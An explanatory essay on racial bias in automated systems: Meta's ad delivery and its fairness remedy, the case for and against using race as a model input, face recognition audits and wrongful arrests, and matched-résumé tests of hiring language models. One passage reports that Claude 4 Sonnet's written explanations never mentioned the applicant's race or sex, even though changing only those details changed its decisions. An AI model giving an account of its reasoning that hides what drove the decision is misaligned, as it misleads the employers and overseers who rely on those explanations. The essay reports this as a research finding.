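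Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement, but it does report their region. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then use the regional figures to estimate how many people of each race had seen each advertisement.

They then ran advertisements for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience more than 70% white, while those for janitors reached one more than 75% Black. Some housing advertisements reached an audience over 72% Black, and others reached one as little as 51% Black. The researchers ran the housing advertisements twice, swapping the regions the second time, so that local differences in taste would not be mistaken for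 racial ones.

Users' reactions could have caused the skew if Facebook had learned from early clicks. To check, the researchers used pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" squares to different audiences, about as unequally as the visible pictures. Its software was evidently classifying the image and predicting who would be interested. This test concerned sex, but the job and housing results suggest that Facebook's software made similar predictions involving race.

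None of this shows whether Facebook used race itself as an input. The US government later alleged that the company's algorithms relied partly on protected traits. Better evidence of reconstruction comes from Special Ad Audiences, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. After a 2019 settlement, Facebook built it to ignore traits such as age, gender and postcode, but outside researchers found that its audiences were still demographically skewed.

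### The remedy for Facebook's advertisements

The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022 and settled at once. According to the department's summary, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, dropped Special Ad Audiences for housing and agreed to build a system to even out ad delivery. Meta launched this Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023. That October it voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, according to its announcement, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

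The system uses race to test and correct the results. Meta estimates users' race from surname and postcode, by a calculation like the one above, and compares each group's share of the people eligible to see an advertisement, weighted by how many advertisements they normally see, with its share of actual views. The variance is

V = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|,

summed over the groups. If 30% of the eligible views belong to Black users but they receive 50% of the actual ones, and everyone else receives 50% instead of 70%, V is 0.2, so a fifth of the views would have to move. When V is too high, software raises or lowers the bids for particular users. It receives the group totals and a numerical summary of each user, but not the user's race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used race directly.

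In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by running pairs of identical advertisements and labelling only one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, so the system does what the settlement required. It also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%. In four of six tests with a hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less often, so neither gained exposure from the fairer delivery.

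The settlement's definitions allow this. The settlement counts views, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives advertisements equal weight whatever their size. Meta has to keep racial disparities within 10% for 81% of larger housing advertisements, and could meet that target without correcting the biggest campaigns. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta has done so, but the official reviewer works from totals that Meta supplies and doesn't check for it.

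The remedy was weaker for job and credit advertisements, where it was voluntary. The same hair-product advertisement went to an audience that was 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled it as housing and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit offer, not far from the 60–65% with no correction. Imana and colleagues also tried giving each group its own share of the budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less. The loss of reach therefore comes from Meta's design and is not an unavoidable result of balancing the audience.

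Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. *Into the Unknown*, published in May 2026, still describes the system as running on housing, job and credit advertisements. Meta is now also in a dispute over college advertisements. A suit alleges that it steers for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users and public colleges' advertisements towards white users. A court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the suit in July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

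### The case for including race

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, published in 2018, that a designer who cares about a disadvantaged group should usually give the model race. Imagine a college that wants students who will do well and also wants to admit more Black students. However many places it sets aside for each group, it does best by filling them with the members of that group who are most likely to succeed. To find them, it needs the most accurate prediction for each group,

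r(x, g) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g),

where G is the applicant's race. Dropping G can leave the ranking within a group unchanged or make it worse, but cannot improve it. A preference for fairness is then a reason to set different thresholds, and no reason to blur the predictions.

Including race improves predictions most when another input predicts outcomes differently across groups. If private tutoring raises many white applicants' test scores without improving their later grades, a given score predicts better grades for a Black applicant than for a white one. A race-blind model predicts the same average grade for both, which underrates the Black applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this on a national survey that followed American pupils from 1988 and recorded their later college grades. For any given share of Black students admitted, the model that used race selected a class with fewer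 low grades than the race-blind model did.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that Y is the right target and that the labels are accurate. If the label is arrests, adding race can backfire in the same way as adding neighbourhood. The argument also assumes that the operator is willing and legally able to set a separate threshold for each group. With one threshold for everybody, adding race helps whichever group the race-blind model underrated, which can be the group already ahead.

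### Legal and moral objections

American law prohibits most uses of race as an input, because using it to make a decision about a person is close to the definition of disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a college that followed the 2018 proposal today would almost certainly lose in court. In Europe, an operator can almost never justify direct discrimination by race.

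Using race as an input raises moral objections whether or not the law allows it. People cannot change their race, and scoring them by it means judging them partly by what others in the group have done. Defenders rightly answer that every prediction treats people as members of some group, such as tenants or 30-year-olds, but few of those groups have a history of exclusion that the prediction could prolong. For instance, when Dutch authorities treated nationality as a risk factor for welfare fraud, they put people under suspicion for something that was no evidence of their own conduct.

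Race is also a poor measurement. The kidney formula had two categories and no rule for which applied to a patient with one Black parent. Adjusting for race can make the effects of inequality look natural. If polluted air and poverty have damaged the lungs of many Black patients, lowering the expected lung volume for Black patients treats that damage as normal. The Markup describes a similar complaint from Black players in the National Football League, who alleged that the league assumed they started with lower cognitive function, which made it harder for them to win compensation for dementia.

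This last objection seems the most serious for medicine, because it applies even when the adjustment is statistically accurate. It is weaker against Kleinberg and colleagues' example, where knowing an applicant's race would correct for an unfair advantage instead of hiding one.

### What evidence each choice needs

A designer who wants to use race should have to show that it reduces errors, measured against the true outcome, near the decision threshold. Average accuracy across all patients is weak evidence of accuracy for those near an eGFR of 20. The designer should also try to identify what race is a proxy for, since a direct measurement such as cystatin C may work better. If race still improves accuracy, someone must also determine who bears the remaining errors and whether the law permits using race at all.

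Designers also need evidence to justify leaving race out, although they often treat it as the safe default. They can test the choice by training a second model to predict race from the remaining inputs. If it predicts race well, the first model could be sorting people by race, though only a comparison of outcomes and errors by group will show whether it does. Removing the inputs that most reveal race from the first model, one at a time, then shows which of them improve its predictions and which mostly indicate race. An input such as past arrests may do both, in which case the designer should measure how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

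Testing an algorithm for racial bias and correcting it requires data on race. Many operators don't hold it and some are wary of collecting it, although EU law now permits the use of this sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions. Operators can estimate group totals from surnames and postcodes, but these estimates are wrong about many individuals, and the errors may affect some groups more than others. The designer needs to measure the benefit, such as how many different people saw a job offer, and report each group's total before and after the correction as well as the gap between groups. Otherwise a system can meet its target by giving everyone less. Someone outside the company should be able to repeat the test, as Imana and colleagues did with $20 advertisements.

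## Testing errors by group: face analysis and wrongful arrests

After training a model, a designer should measure how often it is wrong for each group of people, because a good average can hide bad results for a small group. Face analysis is the best-known example, partly because outsiders needed only photographs to test it.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in spring 2017. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers counted the three lightest types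 as lighter and the three darkest as darker. They grouped people by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and cover people who look very different.

| Faces wrongly labelled | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
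| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but Microsoft's and IBM's figures only add up if they are the plain share of each group's faces that the software got wrong.)

Microsoft's total shows how the averaging works. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%, so the overall error was

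0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3%.

In IJB-A, a US government set of test photographs, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's software had been tested on that mix and each group's error rate had stayed the same, its overall error would have been 2.2%, just over a third of the rate actually measured.

Face++'s results show why it matters to test combinations of traits. Almost all of its errors were on women, and most of those were on darker-skinned women, while it was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men. Results by skin type alone hide this difference, giving only an error rate of 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones.

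Poor photography in some parliaments could have caused the gaps, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately analysed the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included people of many skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of the Microsoft software's errors in this group involved darker-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

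### What happened after the companies were named

These figures describe software from 2017. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the new versions on the same portraits and found that error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women.

"Actionable Auditing" also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Overall error was 8.66% for Amazon and 6.60% for Kairos, but for darker-skinned women it was 31.37% and 22.50%, roughly what the first audit had found for that group at the companies it named.

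The speed of the repairs suggests that the fault was easy to fix once a company had a reason to look for it. It is weaker evidence that public naming prompted the repairs. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos before, so they might have been improving too, and two companies are a small comparison group. The named companies also knew which kind of portrait the auditors would use. A product can improve on portraits of politicians without improving as much on other pictures, so a public test needs new images each time.

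### Labelling, verifying and searching

*Gender Shades* tested how well software describes a face. Face recognition is a different task, which establishes who the person is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) divides it into two uses. In verification, software compares two images, such as a traveller's face and passport photo, to determine whether they show the same person. In identification, it compares one image with a gallery, such as a police force's mugshots.

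| Task | A false positive | A false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying one person | A stranger gets into someone's phone or account | The owner can't get in |
| Searching a database | An innocent person becomes a suspect | The search misses the culprit |

In both uses, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the software scores how similar two templates are. For verification, the operator sets a threshold score above which two images count as the same person. A search can use a threshold too, but many police systems return a list of the people with the most similar faces, even if the culprit isn't in the gallery.

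A low error rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low error rate on another. *Gender Shades* is therefore a reason to test police face recognition searches by group, but it doesn't measure the errors in those searches.

### The US government's tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, measured those errors on a large scale. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers, and used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Vendors use different scales for their similarity scores, so the same threshold means different things in different products. According to Privacy SOS, a campaign site, the researchers therefore found the threshold at which each algorithm gave white men a fixed false positive rate, such as 1 in 10,000, and then measured the rate for everyone else at that threshold.

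Most of the algorithms performed worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. When NIST tested database searches with 1.6 million FBI mugshots, it found more false positives for Black women. But NIST said that some algorithms did not have this problem, and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

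The technology think tank ITIF took this as vindication. In *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), it stressed that some highly accurate search algorithms had differences too small to detect, and that most algorithms missed Black men less often than white men. Both readings of the study are correct, because critics were describing the typical algorithm and ITIF the best ones. A police force needs the result for the exact version of the product it uses. In slides from 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy, but warns that operators may keep running old algorithms.

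NIST still tests new products, and its *FRTE Demographics* table, last updated in March 2025, summarises how each verification algorithm's errors vary by age, sex and race. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, false positive rates in the 2024 results were often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, though the absolute differences were often below one percentage point. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that top-ranked algorithms now show very low differences between groups. The Federation of American Scientists nevertheless concludes that better accuracy has not eliminated the gaps. The best products have nearly closed them on good photographs, but the field as a whole has not.

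A tiny absolute difference can still matter in a search, because the software makes so many comparisons. If the false positive rate for each comparison is f and the gallery holds N people, the expected number of false matches is about

N × f.

Suppose f is one in a million for group A and one in 10,000 for group B. The difference is about 0.01 percentage points, but searching a million group A faces for a group A suspect will produce one false match on average, and the equivalent search for group B will produce 100. Florida's police search system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

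### Detroit: the arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. A facial recognition search had wrongly matched him to a poor-quality surveillance image, and a witness had then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours.

Williams sued, and Detroit settled for $300,000 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The city also barred its officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup, as Yu and Wessler explain in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Indiana has a similar rule in state law.

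The rule targets the lineup because a lineup after a face search is much weaker evidence than it looks. The value of a lineup depends on a ratio:

P(witness picks the suspect | suspect is guilty) ÷ P(witness picks the suspect | suspect is innocent).

Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses shown a set of photographs pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and an innocent one 10% of the time if police suspected that person for reasons unrelated to appearance. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. But a face search selects people because they look like the culprit. The other photographs show people chosen to resemble the suspect, so they usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.2, and the identification adds almost nothing. Even an honest and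 certain witness may only be repeating the software's mistake.

### The Jacksonville cases

The most detailed account of how a false match led to an arrest comes from a lawsuit in Florida. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is helping Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who is white, sue the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations.

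In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed a computer screen showing the surveillance video. The man's face was blurred, turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the picture through a face search and reported a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

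The investigating officer called Dillon, who said he had never visited the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The restaurant's manager had described the culprit as a regular customer. But when another officer showed her six photographs, she chose Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. The warrant application cited the match and the lineup but left out the phone call, the camera records, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

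The "93%" was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the video. If that man was not in the database, the chance was zero, however high the score.

Jalil Richardson, a Black man from Charlotte, North Carolina, lost much more time. Jacksonville officers were looking for someone who had sold a stolen car in a supermarket car park in April 2025. A face search returned Richardson with a score of 85%, and the buyer and the buyer's brother picked him out of photo lineups. He spent 33 days in a North Carolina jail and about 50 more in Jacksonville, as reported in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children because of the arrest.

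*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) reports another Jacksonville case, that of a 38-year-old man Payne calls Nick. He lost his freedom and $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter.

### The software's part and the investigators' part

In these cases, the software returned an innocent person who looked like the culprit. Better software would do this less often but could not eliminate the error in searches of a large gallery, especially when the search uses a photograph of a screen. The investigators chose the picture, treated the score as an identification and, in Dillon's case, allegedly withheld the evidence against the match.

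The agencies involved all say that a match is only a lead. Jacksonville's sheriff said he would throw out an officer who offered him a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Pinellas County, which runs the search system, blames the investigators, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The sheriff's office defends Richardson's arrest by citing the two witnesses, who each spent about half an hour with the seller, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. That is a better reason than the manager's glimpse of a customer, because long contact should help a witness. But if the search returns a lookalike, the witnesses may both pick him because of the resemblance, so their choices are not two independent checks on the search.

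Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy calling matches "strictly investigative leads", but according to the ACLU, it did not specify what further evidence officers needed. Detroit's rule is stronger because it specifies a combination of evidence that is insufficient. Prosecutors said the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause against Richardson, but Detroit no longer accepts that combination.

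By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches, most of them of Black people. Higher false positive rates could explain part of this, but so could more frequent searches for Black suspects or more Black faces in mugshot galleries. Where the software is installed can also create a disparity. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so its customers there would have faced more false accusations even if the software's error rates had been equal across groups. The list of arrests is not enough to separate these causes or to calculate an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it, and nobody has published how many were mistaken.

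Dillon's arrest also shows the limits of testing by group. Software with identical error rates for Black and white people could still have picked him, and the same investigation would have followed.

### How to test by group

The reviewer first decides which groups to compare. Race and sex are usually the legal minimum, and *Gender Shades* shows that their combinations need separate results. Skin tone may also be worth recording because it is visible in the image, though a research review covered in Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors including cultural norms* found no consensus that it is the main cause of the differences in error rates between groups. Broad categories can also hide gaps. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody knows whether software performs equally well on Vietnamese and Korean faces, for example.

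Each combination then needs enough people. Suppose a reviewer tests 50 people from one group and the software gets five wrong, an error rate of 10%. Another 50 people from the same group would probably give a different figure. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. With a measured error rate p, n people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

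[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

| People tested | Errors | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 9.2% to 10.9% |

If the software makes five mistakes in a test on 50 people, its true error rate could plausibly be as low as one in 23 or as high as one in five. Comparing two groups of this size is harder still. If the software makes only one mistake about 50 people in a second group, the measured rates are 10% and 2%. But if the true rates were equal, chance would split the six errors at least this unevenly about one time in five.

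A perfect score on a small group does not prove that a system is accurate for that group. If the true error rate were 5.8%, a test of 50 people would still produce no errors one time in twenty. The South African portraits in *Gender Shades* included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the absence of errors in that group is weak evidence on its own. The main result is much firmer because the full set had about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to estimate Microsoft's error rate for them at between about 16% and 26%, far above its rate for lighter-skinned men.

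Measuring rare errors takes far more data. Fifty people make only 1,225 pairs, so at a false positive rate of one in 10,000 the expected number of false matches is 0.12. The test would probably find none, even for a group with half or twice that rate. This is why NIST needs millions of images, and why a police force can't check a vendor's claims about false matches with a few staff photographs. Testing takes more work with each added combination of traits, because each needs its own sample and accurate records of who belongs to it.

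Test images should resemble those the operator will use. Official portraits and mugshots are well lit and show the face from the front, but surveillance pictures are often dim or taken at an angle. The Federation of American Scientists warns that gaps in error rates between groups may be larger on surveillance images than in standard tests. A realistic test of a police search would include blurred and angled faces, galleries as large as the real one, and some culprits who aren't in the gallery. It would also include the officers who review the results. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated searches, so a human check does not guarantee that the software's mistakes will be caught.

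The reviewer should report both kinds of error for every group, with the number of people tested and the interval around each rate. The reviewer should also give both the ratio and the absolute difference between groups, since "100 times worse" and "less than one percentage point" can describe the same result. The software version, image source and threshold should be included too, because a gap that is small at one threshold can be large at another, as happened in the British tests. If a group was too small for a useful estimate, the reviewer should say so and collect more data before anyone relies on the system for that group.

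## Testing hiring software with matched applications

To test hiring software, a tester can write a job application, then change the applicant's apparent race while keeping everything else the same.

The best-known failure of hiring software concerns sex, not race. Amazon built a tool to screen résumés and scrapped it because it discriminated against women, as Wilson and Caliskan note in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. Amazon has never published the scores, so outsiders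 can't tell whether the tool kept any woman from being hired.

### Changing only the name

Economists developed the matched-application test to study human recruiters. They send employers equivalent applications under names typical of different races, then count the replies. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026).

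The same test works on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions about a document, such as whether to interview the person who wrote it. Suppose a tester submits n pairs of applications. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the white-named applicant, and c the number in which it accepts only the Black-named one. The racial gap in acceptance rates is

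(b − c) ÷ n.

Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer don't affect the gap. To check whether chance could explain it, the tester can use McNemar's test, which calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c).

If names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with 24,024 pairs. The model gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so the acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named applicants. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference (the test statistic is about 186).

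A matched test detects only different treatment of applications that are equivalent except for the name. Duke Power's diploma requirement, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1971, would have passed, because the company would have turned away any applicant without a diploma, whatever their name. A reviewer has to compare the selection rates of real applicants by race to find the disparity such a requirement causes.

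### Résumé ranking in 2024

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. An employer can use one to rank résumés by how closely each matches a job description. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé, with a first name that signalled race and sex. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job, they took the closest-matching 10% of résumés and tested whether the groups appeared equally often.

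| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White and Black names, equally common in text | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

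In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, roughly in line with the sizes of the two populations. The last row shows that when the researchers used white names as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in most tests. Much of the original result may therefore come from how common the names were. The test with rarer white names is better evidence about race itself, but the main experiment better represents what would happen to real applicants, who would lose out whatever the cause.

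The 85.1% figure measures how often a significant gap appeared, not how large it was. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that a shortlist of 50 could favour white applicants by 30 to 20 or by 50 to 0. They re-analysed one model's rankings of white and Black men, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one for each shortlist. The ratio averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.04 to 1. It was below the four-fifths rule's cut-off of 0.8 in 55% of cases, but below two-thirds in only 21%. Because the lower rate is always divided by the higher, whichever group it belongs to, some ratios would fall below 1 even if the model had no overall preference.

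### Dialect as a sign of race

Removing names from applications would not remove every sign of race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and translated versions in standard American English. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects. They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured

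P(x | text),

the probability the model gave to a continuation x, such as "intelligent" or the name of a job. Comparing these probabilities across the two dialects shows which words the model associates more with each.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The jobs most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, and the least associated included psychologist, professor and economist. Across 65 occupations, those more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, had improved the models' explicit statements about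 race but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

The models saw tweets and no qualifications, so this was not a test of hiring decisions. Many applicants also write their résumés in standard English, whatever they speak at home, so the result matters most for software that reads social media posts or other informal writing. It also shows that a model can do well when someone asks it about race and badly when race is only implied.

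### Tests of newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2024 and April 2026 in the same way as GPT-3.5-turbo. They matched invented candidates to 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". No newer model significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine differences are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

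| Model | Released | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | No significant difference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant difference |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that companies' later training of their models caused it. The evidence covers newer models from eight developers but only one older model, and the study did not test any training methods. The researchers say that a gap in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

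Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps when they made the task more realistic. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.) They found almost no gap in a simple test using real résumés and instructions not to discriminate. They then added information an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When they used Meta's information, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

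Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone at this step, so the researchers replaced it with an earlier version. Across all the conditions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The results changed little when the researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description of its culture that praised diversity and might have explained the direction of the bias.

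The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its explanations never mentioned either. An employer that finds nothing objectionable in the explanations has learned little about whether race affected the decision.

They also tested a remedy that works inside the model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for Black and white people, and took the direction of the difference between them, u. They then changed each list v to

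v − (v · u − m)u,

where m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. This moves every applicant to the same neutral point on the model's internal scale for race. They did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model don't normally have.

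### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from combining results for men and women. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had a GPT model score about 361,000 invented résumés. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. The average difference between Black and white applicants was only 0.074 points, so a test that ignored sex would have mostly hidden the penalty for Black men.

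Results also depend on what the model is asked to do, so a model could favor women for interviews but suggest paying them less. Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model accepted women more often than men. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including another DeepSeek model, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five estimated higher salaries for men, by 1% to 3% on average, although part of the gap came from descriptions such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Racial differences were less consistent across the models.

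Testers also signal race in different ways, and no signal conveys only race. A name can also suggest class or education. Keita and colleagues added memberships and languages to their résumés, some of which could count as relevant experience, so they don't attribute the differences between racial groups to race alone.

How selective the employer is can change the gap even if the model's underlying bias stays the same. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100, and a Black-sounding name adds one point. The name changes the decision only for applicants within a point of the threshold. If 1% of applicants are that close, the gap in acceptance rates is one percentage point. If 10% are, it is ten. In general, for a small shift s in the score, the gap is about

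s × f(t),

where f(t) is how densely applicants' scores are packed around the threshold t. A threshold that nearly everyone passes can hide a bias that a stricter one would reveal. This may be one reason why Karvonen and Marks found gaps when they told models to be selective, though they did not test the explanation.

Even a clear gap between the scores for two names doesn't show whether the model raised one score or lowered the other, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested résumés with no name. Some models scored named résumés lower than the nameless version, and others scored them higher. One Gemini model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had a Black, Hispanic or white applicant's name than when it had no name.

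To settle these questions, an employer has to test its own system rather than rely on the most reassuring study. It has to use its own job descriptions, instructions and threshold, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The test should use many names for each combination of race and sex, matched for how common they are. It should also include other signals, such as colleges, and a version with no name. Some models give different answers to the same request, so the employer should also submit the same applications twice to measure how often the answer changes when the application hasn't.

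### From a language model to a product

Most of these studies tested general-purpose language models with instructions that researchers wrote. A commercial hiring product may use a different model, combine its output with fixed rules about qualifications, or only sort applications for a recruiter to read. Its results also depend on how each employer sets it up. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description, which real screening would include.

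There is little evidence on the products themselves. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that no one had independently audited a résumé-screening product for racial or gender bias, because most vendors keep their software closed. One audit of a hiring tool, done with the vendor's cooperation, found no adverse impact but relied on assumptions that make the result hard to generalise. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with a model built for hiring and concluded that a well-designed system can be both fair and accurate. The company that ran the comparison owned the hiring model, so the result needs independent confirmation.

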